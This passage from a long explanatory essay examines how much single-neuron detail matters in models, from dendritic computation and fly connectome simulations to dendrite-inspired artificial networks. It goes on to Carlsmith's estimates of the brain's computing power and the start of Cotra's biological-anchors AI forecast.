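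A model that fires often will match some spikes by luck, so the usual score corrects for chance:

Γ = (N_match − N_chance) / [½(N_cell + N_model)] × 1/(1 − 2rΔ)

N_cell and N_model are the numbers of spikes from the cell and the model, r is the model's firing rate, and N_match is the number of spikes that coincide to within a time Δ. N_chance, which equals 2rΔ × N_cell, is the number of matches that random spikes at the same rate would produce. Suppose the cell and the model each fire 100 times in 10 seconds, and 70 spikes match to within 4 milliseconds. Chance accounts for 8 of these, and the score is about 0.67. A perfect model scores 1. The cell's spikes shift slightly when the experimenter repeats the same current, so even two recordings from the same cell score below 1, and a fair comparison takes this variation into account.

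Simple point neurons did very well in the competition. The best entries were close variants of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, with a threshold that jumps after each spike and then gradually falls back. They predicted most of the spikes that the cell itself reproduced from one repetition to the next. The cell body and axon therefore turn current into spikes in a fairly simple way. But the electrode delivered current directly to the cell body, so the competition did not test how dendrites process their inputs.

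In *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions* (2018), Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues simulated a layer 2/3 pyramidal cell and its dendrites with a compartmental model. They adjusted the cell's input until the voltage in its dendrites resembled recordings from the visual cortex of living mice. More than 600 excitatory synapses fired in 13 groups, each on its own part of the dendritic tree, which makes dendritic spikes more likely. The researchers then switched off the cell's ordinary spikes and tried to predict the voltage at its cell body.

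Their simplest model spreads each input spike out over time, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. It explained about 90% of the variance in the voltage. Dividing the dendritic tree into 23 subunits, each with its own S-shaped response, raised this only to 91.5%. When the researchers varied how strongly the inputs fired and how closely they were synchronized, the simple model always explained at least 80%, and extra layers of subunits added at most two percentage points. In a model of a hippocampal pyramidal cell, one unit with an S-shaped response explained more than 90%, and five subunits explained more than 95%.

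The dendrites' active channels affected the cell mostly by changing the weights of its inputs. With the channels in place, each excitatory input had a larger and longer effect at the cell body, but the effects still added up almost linearly. Ujfalussy and colleagues also found that standard slice experiments can be misleading. When they stimulated neighbouring synapses one after another, as in those experiments, the ratio of NMDA to AMPA receptors determined whether the combined response was larger or smaller than the sum of the individual responses. Under lifelike input, cells with different ratios behaved almost identically.

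A model that explains 90% of the variance in a neuron's voltage has a typical error of about 32% of the voltage's standard deviation. If the voltage fluctuates by 5 millivolts, the error is about 1.6 millivolts, which can shift or remove a spike when the voltage is close to the threshold. Most of the unexplained variance came from dendritic sodium spikes, which Kim and colleagues later found to be important for spike timing. An extended version of the model predicted spike times only with limited precision. The result is therefore compatible with Beniaguev and colleagues' finding that a deep network was needed, since they predicted spikes to the millisecond and used a different cell. Which result matters more for a brain depends on whether the neurons that receive the spikes respond to their exact timing.

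### One circuit with two kinds of neuron

Researchers at the Allen Institute for Brain Science built the same circuit twice, once with detailed neurons and once with simple ones. *Building and simulating a biophysically detailed network model* (Billeh, Gratiy and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulation of a mouse's primary visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons, about 51,000 of them detailed models of individual cells. Its visual input comes through 17,400 filters that imitate cells of the thalamus. *Brain Modeling ToolKit* explains that this lets researchers show the simulation the same films they show to awake mice.

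The finished model, published in 2020, also had a second version with the same connections but only point neurons. The two versions produced similar distributions of firing rates, and the point-neuron version needed about a thousandth of the computing time. Its neurons were somewhat more complex than the basic integrate-and-fire model, with two extra variables for slower processes, and they came in 111 types.

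This is the most direct comparison available, but it doesn't rule out that neuron complexity matters. The researchers tuned both networks to match recordings, and tuning the synapses can compensate for errors in the neurons. A distribution of firing rates shows how many cells fire at each rate, not which cells fire or when. Most importantly, the Allen Institute's detailed cells had active channels at the cell body but passive dendrites, so neither version could produce dendritic spikes.

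Differences do appear in finer measurements. The Allen Institute's *Layer IV model of mouse primary visual cortex* reports that replacing all the detailed cells in a model of one cortical layer with point neurons gave qualitatively similar results. However, cells became more selective for orientation when each input changed the voltage instantly, and the gamma oscillation, a rhythm of roughly 30 to 80 cycles a second, largely disappeared.

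Rimehaug, Stasik and colleagues used the detailed model of visual cortex to reproduce both the spikes and the electrical currents that electrodes pick up between cells. They could change the firing rates by adjusting synapse strengths, with little effect on the currents. Moving synapses to other parts of the dendrites changed the currents but, in this circuit, made little difference to the firing rates. A point neuron has no dendrites, so a model made of point neurons cannot reproduce these currents directly.

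More recent models make simple neurons more accurate by training them. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, a 2026 preprint, trains a network of about 67,000 spiking neurons to match recordings from mouse visual cortex. The trained network also generalizes to new stimuli, so the training probably did more than hide the neurons' errors on the stimuli it used.

Changing the neurons in a circuit can still change how the circuit behaves. *Building on models* (Plesser, Davison and colleagues, 2025) reviews a widely used model of one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann, who created the model, used the same integrate-and-fire neuron for every cell to isolate the effects of the wiring. Antonio Roque's group later kept the wiring and replaced the neurons. Giving different populations different types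 of neuron strongly affected the network's spontaneous activity, but making the neurons fire partly at random made no notable difference.

### When detail averages out

A short calculation suggests why these two changes had such different effects. Suppose that each neuron's response consists of what a simple model predicts plus a departure from it that is peculiar to that neuron. If the departures have variance σ² and any two neurons' departures have correlation ρ, the average over N neurons still departs from the simple prediction with variance

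σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

If the departures of 1,000 neurons are uncorrelated, the typical error of their average is about 3% of a single neuron's. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 32%, and adding more neurons hardly reduces it. Random firing averages out because it varies independently from cell to cell, but the properties of a cell type do not, because thousands of cells share them.

Irving's suggestion that errors in imitating single neurons may cancel out in a large group therefore depends on the errors being unrelated. It also depends on what the next neurons do with the signals. Unrelated departures disappear from an average, but a neuron that weights each input separately can use them. Suppose that cells of type A respond a little more than additively to two inputs, and cells of type B a little less:

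A = x₁ + x₂ + ½x₁x₂
B = x₁ + x₂ − ½x₁x₂

| Active inputs | A | B | Average | 2.5B − 1.5A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |

The average of the two cells' outputs is the sum of the inputs, as if both cells were linear. The weighted sum in the last column is XOR. A learning process that finds these two weights lets the network use the cells' nonlinearity, which cancels out in the average, to compute a new function.

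If each response carries the same amount of independent noise, the XOR signal is about four times as noisy as the average. If the departures were a tenth as large, it would be about 40 times as noisy, and few circuits could use it. The extra complexity therefore matters only if the departures are large enough and repeat reliably when the same input returns, learning can adjust the synapses that transmit them, and the extra function improves performance on the task. Otherwise a simple neuron model will do almost as well, however complicated the real cell is.

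### Simple neurons wired like a fly's brain

The fruit fly offers a strong test of simple neuron models because researchers have mapped its connectome, the complete wiring diagram of its brain. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned this map into a network of about 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. All have the same threshold, leak and delays. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and each neuron's transmitter, identified by software, determines whether it excites or inhibits. The only free parameter was the effect of a single synapse. By the model's equations, about 160 synapses have to be active at once to make a resting neuron fire.

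The researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and followed the signal to a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, its extendable mouthparts. With the real wiring, the signal reached the motor neuron in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it reached the motor neuron in only 1 of 100 simulations.

They then tested predictions in living flies. In the largest test, they used light to switch on 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and checked whether the fly extended its proboscis.

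| | Fly extended its proboscis | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted none | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Since most types have no effect, always predicting "no" would have been right 87% of the time. The model's more impressive result was finding 10 of the 14 types that do have an effect, with only one false alarm. Of all 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this screen.

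Some of the model's predictions were new. In the model, neurons that respond to low concentrations of salt inhibited the motor neuron, and experiments confirmed that they suppress extension of the proboscis, although they had seemed likely to encourage feeding. In the circuit for grooming the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model correctly predicted that only one group would activate it strongly.

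Shiu and colleagues explain most of the model's failures without referring to dendrites. Neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, so the model's predictions were wrong for cells that work by inhibiting others. Its predictions were also wrong for a cell that probably releases neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act over longer distances than ordinary synapses do. The model leaves out the shapes of neurons, direct electrical connections between them, and the animal's internal state, such as hunger.

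In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used the fly's wiring to build a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections. The network has only 734 free parameters because all neurons of a type share the same properties. Most of the neurons are point neurons that pass on graded voltages instead of spikes, as many neurons in the fly's visual system do. The researchers trained 50 versions of the network to detect motion in films, without using any recordings of neural activity.

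They then compared the ten best versions with 26 earlier studies. The typical prediction of the ten was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference between brightening and darkening was known, while the single best version was correct for 30. The networks also predicted which cells detect motion. The best-performing group of versions wrongly predicted the responses of Tm4, a well-studied cell type.

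Simple neurons worked well, but they needed time constants and other properties that fit their cell type, as well as the right wiring. With the right wiring but random values for the neurons and synapses, the networks still predicted responses to brightening and darkening, but not the direction of motion. Merging all excitatory types into one and all inhibitory types into another made the predictions about as poor as random values did. Even with the right wiring and training, some versions of one motion-detecting cell preferred the wrong direction.

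The neuron CT1 was an exception to the point-neuron approach. It spans the whole visual system on one side of the brain, and its branches are so electrically separate that Lappalainen and colleagues modeled it as 1,442 compartments, one in each of two regions for each of the 721 columns that make up the visual field. CT1's complexity matters to the circuit, but the network represents it well by treating each compartment as another simple unit.

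Both models show that networks of simple neurons can predict much about a fly's brain, but they are weaker evidence about pyramidal cells. Lappalainen and colleagues justify their point neurons by the small size of many cells in this part of the fly's brain. The fly connectome has about 400 synapses per neuron, compared with roughly 30,000 on a human layer 2/3 cell. The tests also mostly concern whether a cell responds and to what, not exactly when it spikes. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, argues that discarding dendrites limits such models to predictions about populations of neurons. That limit seems too strict for the fly, where many successful predictions were about identified cell types, but it may well apply to the precise activity of individual cells.

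*From perception to valence*, a 2025 study of how flies come to like sweet tastes, reused the model by Shiu and colleagues and adjusted its one free parameter to control how far signals spread. Newer maps also cover more of the nervous system. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025) covers 166,691 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) describes another map that joins the two. Such maps make it possible to follow signals from the brain to the legs and wings, though neither map is itself a simulation. With the earlier model, researchers could follow complete paths only to motor neurons in the brain, such as those that control the proboscis.

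### Why the worm has been harder

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, decades before the fly's. Yet no simulation reproduces most of its behaviour. Some argue that if neurons were simple, such a small nervous system should have been easy to simulate long ago.

The comparison with the fly is partly unfair to the worm, because people often judge worm simulations by whether they reproduce the animal's full behaviour. The fly models succeeded on a few short paths, such as the one from tasting something to moving the mouthparts, and nobody has used them to reproduce the fly's full behaviour.

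Missing data explains at least part of the difficulty. A wiring diagram does not directly show whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strong it is. Lappalainen and colleagues tested the effect of this missing information with artificial networks that classified handwritten digits. They rebuilt each network from its wiring, trained the copy on the same task and compared the activity of matching units. With the wiring alone, the correlation was 0.85 for networks with 10% of possible connections, but only 0.38 for networks with 80%. Adding noisy estimates of the connections' strengths raised it above 0.9 in both cases.

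The worm also uses signals that the wiring diagram doesn't include. Shiu and colleagues cite experiments in which anatomical connections alone poorly predicted how activity spreads through the worm's neurons, partly because neurons also signal outside their synapses. Even a perfect model of each neuron could fail if it didn't receive these signals.

However, the details of single neurons may matter more in a worm, as Byrnes suggested. Its 302 neurons belong to 118 classes, about 2.6 per class, so the quirks of individual neurons have little chance to average out. Having so few copies of each neuron also makes data scarcer. Hundreds of neurons of the same type in the fly's visual system can share parameters, while the worm needs separate values for almost every pair of cells. Most worm neurons also signal with graded voltages, so a spiking model is a poor starting point, although graded voltages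 don't necessarily require complicated neurons.

Slow progress in modeling the worm is therefore poor evidence that neurons are too complex for simple models. A better test would give simple and detailed neuron models the same wiring, chemical signals and recordings, and compare how well they predict new recordings. If the detailed models still predicted better, the complexity of neurons would be part of the explanation for the slow progress. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) cites work that has already fitted whole-brain models of the worm to neural data using anatomical constraints.

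### Artificial networks with dendrites

Matching a brain with a network of simple neurons shows which details can be left out, while building an artificial network from more complex units shows whether learning can make use of them. The result depends heavily on what the simple and complex networks have in common, because a more complex unit usually brings more parameters, more calculation or different wiring.

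In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (2024, final version 2025), Chavlis and Poirazi designed networks in which each unit has dendrites that sample only part of the input. These networks outperformed ordinary ones on several image classification tasks with significantly fewer adjustable parameters. They were also less prone to overfitting, or learning peculiarities of the training images that don't carry over to new ones. Most of their units responded to several classes of image, whereas units in the ordinary networks tended to specialize in one.

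A network with dendrites can need fewer weights because each dendrite receives only part of the input. Connecting 100 ordinary units to every pixel of a 784-pixel image takes 78,400 weights. If each unit instead has ten dendrites that each receive input from 16 pixels, the dendrites need 16,000 weights and their connections to the cell bodies need another 1,000. The total is less than a quarter as large, even though the network can apply a nonlinear function in 1,000 more places.

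Each dendrite in this example is an artificial unit, and the whole network is an ordinary one that has an extra layer and lacks most of the usual connections. Better performance with the same number of parameters or fewer is evidence that this wiring pattern helps, not that dendrites perform a kind of computation that ordinary units can't. Fewer parameters also don't guarantee proportionally faster training, because the chips that run artificial networks handle full grids of weights more efficiently than scattered connections.

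Other useful properties of dendrites can be added to plain units even more directly. A large dendritic tree with many synapses responds less to each synapse. Bird, Jedlicka and Cuntz (2021), in *Dendritic normalisation improves learning in sparsely connected artificial neural networks*, imitated this by dividing each weight by the number of inputs its unit receives. An input to a unit with 100 connections then has a tenth of the effect it would have on a unit with 10. This improved learning in several kinds of sparse network without adding dendritic branches to the units.

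Networks of richer units can also outperform much larger ordinary networks. *Avoiding Catastrophe* (2022) tested units whose dendrites receive a signal indicating the current task and scale the unit's output accordingly. Only the most active units in each layer stay on. When trained on several tasks at once, a three-layer network of these units far outperformed an ordinary network with 500,000 more parameters. Learning one task changes weights that another task needs, and adding ordinary units doesn't solve this problem. The signal to the dendrites lets different tasks use different units.

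The paper concludes that its network is not equivalent to a larger or deeper ordinary one, which is true of the networks it compared. But scaling a unit's output by a second signal is a form of gating, which programmers can build without dendrites. The advantage came from dividing the units between tasks, so the fairest comparison would be with a network of plain units that has the same task signal, the same kind of gating and the same limit on active units. Similarly, the ELM neuron, which succeeded on long sequences, has a built-in memory that plain units lack.

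### Equal parameters and equal computation

The most literal attempt to build deep networks from biological neurons shows almost no gain in accuracy. In *Going deeper with morphologically detailed neural networks by simulation-based gradient propagation*, He, Du and Huang (2026) built multilayer networks from compartmental models with the branching shape of a mouse pyramidal cell. A parallel set of simple neurons carried the errors backwards as voltages, which the program used to adjust each synapse. The comparison networks had the same layers and the same number of connections, so the test was at equal parameters. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. The detailed network in the convolutional column has dendrites only in the layers after the convolutional ones, which use single-compartment neurons to shorten training.

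| Type of neuron | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with dendrites | 98.42 | 98.96 | 52.63 |
| Cell body only | 98.47 | not tested | 52.60 |
| Ordinary artificial unit | 98.45 | 99.06 | 52.95 |

The mathematics of the model explains why the scores are so close. The dendrites are passive, and the synapses deliver currents that don't depend on the local voltage, so they lack the loss of driving force that lets passive branches compute functions beyond a threshold unit's reach. Once the voltages settle, a neuron's average voltage is

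V = Σ wⱼ × gⱼ × Rⱼ × f(Vⱼ)

where Vⱼ is the voltage of neuron j in the previous layer, wⱼ is the synapse's adjustable weight, gⱼ is a fixed scaling factor, and Rⱼ describes how strongly a current at that point on the tree affects the cell body. The product of w, g and R acts as a single weight, so the neuron computes the same kind of function as an ordinary unit. Active dendrites could give a different result, but He and colleagues left them out to keep the mathematics manageable.

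Dendrites had a small effect in another test. He and colleagues slightly altered images to fool a different network, then tested their own networks on them. With stronger alterations, the detailed network classified about 5.2 percentage points more of the MNIST images correctly than the ordinary one. The version with only cell bodies came within 1.3 points of the detailed network, so about three quarters of the advantage came from something other than dendrites, such as turning the images into spikes. The researchers caution that they did not try alterations designed to fool the detailed network itself.

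With equal computation, the detailed network would perform much worse than an ordinary one. Training it on MNIST took a day on a powerful graphics chip, and training the CIFAR-10 network took a week. An ordinary network with the same design as the MNIST one has about 465,000 weights and needs roughly 10 trillion arithmetic operations for the same training. The same chip could do that in about a second at full speed, or in minutes at the lower speeds typical of small networks. For ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs, He and colleagues estimate that one pass through the training images would take a month with their method.

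This enormous amount of computation is needed mainly because a chip has to simulate dendrites with equations, whereas the membrane of a living cell combines the inputs physically. These comparisons also leave out the space and energy a brain needs for axons, which carry signals between neurons. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) argues that nonlinear dendrites can reduce this need. If a neuron has ten branches that each apply their own threshold, it can combine ten intermediate results inside the cell and send a single output. Ten point neurons doing the same work would each need an axon to pass on their result. Nonlinear dendrites can therefore benefit a brain with limited space and energy, even if an artificial network with the same number of parameters learns just as well without them.

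## Estimating the computing power of a whole brain from single neurons

Most estimates of a brain's computing power multiply the number of its neurons or synapses by a guess at how many operations each one needs. The counts are roughly known, but the guess depends on how much of a neuron's inner detail matters, so the totals differ enormously.

Carlsmith (2020) reviewed the evidence in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted to know when AI systems might perform the tasks that people can. He consulted more than 30 experts and measured computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain,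 and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. Both figures assume suitable software, which may be very hard to create, and enough memory and communication to keep the processors supplied with data.

### Four ways to reach a number

Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the signals that brain cells send each other:

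total FLOP/s = signalling by neurons + learning + other signals

The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith assumes that a neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, so between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. The firing rate is low mainly because the brain's energy supply limits it. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if cortical neurons averaged 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Some older estimates assumed rates of around 100 spikes a second.

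In the simplest model, an arriving spike adds the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage, which takes one operation. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations, to cover the rise and fall of the synapse's conductance and anything else the simple model omits. Across all the brain's synapses, this range gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Working out when each neuron fires takes a similar amount of computation, from 10^13 FLOP/s for a ReLU evaluated every 10 milliseconds to 10^17 for a single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the channels that produce a spike but has no dendrites.

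Learning may add fairly little to the computation needed for signalling. Training an artificial network by gradient descent, the standard method, takes roughly twice as much computation per step as running it, and slower changes in the brain, such as the growth of new synapses, are too rare to need much computation. Carlsmith therefore finds it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s covers both signalling and learning.

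The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose function a computer can already perform. Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that performing the retina's function takes 10^9 calculations a second, and scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight because the retina may not resemble the rest of the brain.

The limit method uses Landauer's principle from physics, according to which erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Using this figure as a limit on FLOP/s assumes that matching the brain takes at most one operation for each bit the brain erases. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed limits of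 this kind, but does not consider the argument conclusive.

The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from the amount of communication between its neurons. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated this amount and assumed that the brain has the same ratio of communication to computation as a few existing computers. This gave 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith mentions the method mainly to encourage further work and did not vet the result.

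### How the estimate treats dendrites

Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to predict when a neuron fires. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested an argument that they add little. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding one input takes 1 operation, and a nonlinear response takes 10. A point neuron needs 1,010 operations. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply their own nonlinear response, the branches need 1,100 operations and the cell body another 20, for a total of 1,120. A tree cannot have more such branches than it has inputs, so even the most elaborate dendrites would raise the total only about elevenfold.

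This works when the model updates every input at every time step, but Carlsmith's estimate for synapses counts operations only when a spike arrives. If 1,000 synapses each receive one spike a second, one spike arrives per millisecond on average, which takes a single operation in the simplest model. Updating 100 branches every millisecond at 10 operations each would take 1,000 times as many. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem but replies that many models of dendrites use fewer branches, and that a program might not have to update them every millisecond.

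The best evidence for a much higher number was the surrogate network that Beniaguev and colleagues had trained to imitate a layer 5 pyramidal cell model. Carlsmith called the result suggestive but did not treat it as strong evidence on its own, because it was new and unreplicated, the network had to predict both voltage and individual spikes very precisely, and a smaller network might have been enough. The ELM neuron later showed that a smaller network was enough.

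Carlsmith also wrote that it would change his mind if neurons could perform useful tasks that people think require very large artificial networks, which would be very strong evidence against simple models. Experiments so far have not shown this. TwinProp trained a simulated cell to compute parity, but a small artificial network can do the same.

The experts Carlsmith consulted disagreed partly because they started from different assumptions. Some assume a simple model is adequate until strong evidence shows otherwise, while others assume biological detail matters until someone shows that leaving it out loses nothing important. The available data rarely meet either standard. Carlsmith warns that the experts were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards lower estimates.

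### Scaling a surrogate network up to a brain

The cost of running the surrogate network for every neuron in a brain follows from its dimensions. It has 1,278 input channels and seven layers of 128 units. In Carlsmith's calculation, which the lead author of the network study told him looked about right, each unit covers 35 milliseconds of the signals from the layer below. Every weight takes one multiplication and one addition per millisecond of simulated time:

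- The first layer has 1,278 × 35 × 128 = 5.73 million weights.
- The other six layers have 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.44 million weights.
- Together they have 9.17 million weights, which take 18.3 million operations.

At 1,000 steps a second, simulating one neuron takes 1.83 × 10^10 FLOP/s, and simulating 100 billion neurons takes 1.8 × 10^21. Carlsmith rounds this to 2 × 10^21 in the text of his report, but a table in the report lists 10^21 because there he counts each multiplication and the addition after it as one operation.

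Even for this one network, the total depends on details that have little to do with the neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues found that accuracy did not depend on how they divided the time window among the layers, as long as the whole network reached equally far back. Each unit needs 1,278 weights per millisecond in the first layer, but only 128 in later layers. If the first layer covered 5 milliseconds and the others 40 each, the network would still reach back 239 milliseconds but would need only 9.5 million operations per step. A program could also avoid almost 99% of the first layer's work by skipping silent inputs, because even at the highest input rates in the simulations, only about 16 of the 1,278 channels carry a spike in a given millisecond.

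In the 2021 online discussion of the study, one participant tried the same calculation, guessing that the network had 100,000 parameters and needed one operation per parameter every millisecond. That makes 10^8 FLOP/s per neuron and 10^19 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons, but the participant wrote 10^17. This error made the study look almost irrelevant to forecasts of AI progress, because a well-known forecast already assumed 10^16. The network also had about 90 times as many parameters as the participant guessed. More recent surrogates are no smaller. The files in *FCI neuron TCNs* take up 59 megabytes per network, or about 15 million weights at four bytes each, although these networks have only three layers.

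The ELM neuron gives a much lower total. Its version with grouped inputs has 8,104 parameters and imitates the same cell about as well, at least by AUC. Each millisecond, it needs two operations for most of these parameters and a few thousand more to update the fading traces of all the inputs, for a total of just under 20,000. For 100 billion neurons, that is about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the total for the older network.

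The table compares these networks with other neuron models, using Carlsmith's figures for the models that are not surrogates.

| Model used for every neuron | Operations per millisecond | FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, evaluated every 10 milliseconds | 0.1 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's spiking point neuron | 13 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | 10^17 |
| ELM neuron, 8,104 parameters | about 20,000 | 2 × 10^18 |
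| ELM neuron, 53,000 parameters | about 110,000 | 10^19 |
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 18 million | 2 × 10^21 |
| Full compartmental model | roughly 10 billion | 10^24 |

The last row is especially uncertain because Carlsmith inferred it from how much faster the convolutional network runs than the compartmental model. The last four rows all describe the same simulated cell, yet they differ by a factor of about 500,000. Such a total therefore depends at least as much on the choice of program as on the brain.

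### Most neurons are not pyramidal cells

Multiplying by 100 billion also treats every neuron as a layer 5 pyramidal cell. In 2009, Frederico Azevedo and colleagues dissolved brain tissue, counted the cell nuclei and estimated that the brain has about 86 billion neurons. About 69 billion were in the cerebellum, 16 billion in the cortex and fewer than 1 billion in the rest of the brain. They examined only four brains, all from men. Alain Goriely argued in 2025 that the average number is much less certain than people assume, but even a large error in the total would matter little compared with the differences in the table.

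How neurons are divided between brain regions matters more. Nearly all neurons in the cerebellum are tiny granule cells. A granule cell typically has about four short dendrites and only a handful of inputs, so there is no reason to think it needs a seven-layer network. If Izhikevich's point neuron model is good enough, simulating all 69 billion neurons in the cerebellum takes about 10^15 FLOP/s. The model is too simple for the cerebellum's Purkinje cells, which have huge dendritic trees, but there are only tens of millions of them.

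About four fifths of the neurons in the cortex are excitatory, and most of those are pyramidal cells, which makes around 13 billion. Using an expensive surrogate only for these cells reduces both totals nearly eightfold:

| Surrogate | Every neuron (100 billion) | Pyramidal cells only (13 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 1.8 × 10^21 | 2.4 × 10^20 |
| ELM neuron, 8,104 parameters | 2 × 10^18 | 2.6 × 10^17 |

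Other corrections would raise the estimate. The simulated rat cell had 1,278 input channels, while a human layer 2/3 pyramidal cell has roughly 30,000 synapses. If each synapse needed its own channel, the ELM neuron would take about 100,000 operations per millisecond, and 13 billion cells would take around 10^18 operations per second. In simulations, human cells are also harder to imitate than rat cells, and inhibitory cells in the cortex have dendrites too.

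The smaller surrogate therefore reduces the total from 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range to roughly three to ten times. The result that looked in 2020 like the best evidence for a very high number now does little to challenge that range, although the smaller network may imitate the cell less well in ways the AUC doesn't measure.

Estimates based on synapses are less sensitive to cell type because granule cells have few synapses. If the other 17 billion neurons receive nearly all of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, they average about 6,000 to 60,000 each. The figure of 30,000 for a human pyramidal cell is within this range.

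### Simulating a brain and matching what it does

A simulation reproduces what happens in a brain at some chosen level of detail. A system matches a brain if it can do the same tasks, such as finding a bug in a program or reviewing a scientific paper, by any method. Simulating a brain and matching one can require very different amounts of computing power, but people often quote estimates for one as if they applied to the other.

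| Estimate | FLOP/s | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina estimate, scaled up | 10^14 | Matching |
| Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 10^13 to 10^17 | Matching, by means of a simplified simulation |
| Surrogate networks, every neuron | 2 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^21 | Simulating each cell's voltage and spikes to the millisecond |
| Compartmental models, every neuron | 10^24 | Simulating the electrical activity inside each cell |
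| Sandberg and Bostrom, single molecules | 10^43 | Simulating the brain's chemistry |

None of these estimates is the minimum needed to match a brain. Carlsmith compares the problem to working out how many bricks a new bridge needs by studying the only existing bridge. If it contains 100,000 bricks, that many are enough, but a better design might use far fewer. He also argues that the number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain has no clear meaning without specifying how closely a computer must resemble the brain or how easily engineers must be able to find its software.

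The computation needed to simulate a brain can differ greatly from what the brain does. A compartmental simulation of every neuron would take 10^24 FLOP/s. By Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, this is over 100 times the number of bits the brain has the energy to erase each second. Most of those operations therefore cannot correspond one-to-one to irreversible steps in the brain. They come from solving the equations for ions and voltages on a digital machine.

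A brain also seems to keep its abilities despite changes that would ruin an exact simulation. Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman changed a single spike out of millions in a large model brain, and within half a second the whole network was firing in a different pattern. People can think even though their neurons fire with some randomness, so if real networks are as sensitive as the model, no useful ability can depend on reproducing the exact sequence of spikes over long periods. Precise timing may still matter over short ones.

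The circuit of about 30 neurons that produces the rhythms of a crab's stomach muscles is a small example of the same thing. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit and found that very different combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties could produce much the same rhythm. Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological details also help it change smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models cannot do. A model can therefore match the circuit on one task with little computation and still fail on another that nobody thought to test.

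A recent result in complexity theory concerns only the time needed to simulate a neuron. Fono, Wedlich and colleagues (2026) proved in *Complexity Theory meets Ordinary Differential Equations* that, for some smooth, easily computed inputs, the time a digital computer needs to calculate the voltage of even a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron to n digits grows faster than any polynomial in n. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. This is because the neuron's voltage is a sum of its past input, with older input weighted less, and mathematicians already knew that summing such a signal over time can be as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle.

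This proof has almost no bearing on estimates for a whole brain, because it concerns what happens as the number of digits grows without limit, and only for specially constructed inputs. Carlsmith cites an estimate that noise limits a neuron's voltage to 6 or 7 meaningful bits, or about two decimal digits. Simulating an integrate-and-fire neuron at ordinary accuracy takes 5 to 13 operations per millisecond. Fono and colleagues point out that the computation required grows just as steeply for simple electrical filters, such as one made from a resistor and a capacitor. Such a filter is another example of something that is hard to simulate but is not a powerful computer.

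### The biological-anchors forecast

The best-known use of Carlsmith's estimate is a forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). TAI, or transformative AI, means AI that affects the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra started from 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and guessed that an AI system with similar abilities would need about ten times as much, because human designs would probably be less efficient than the brain.

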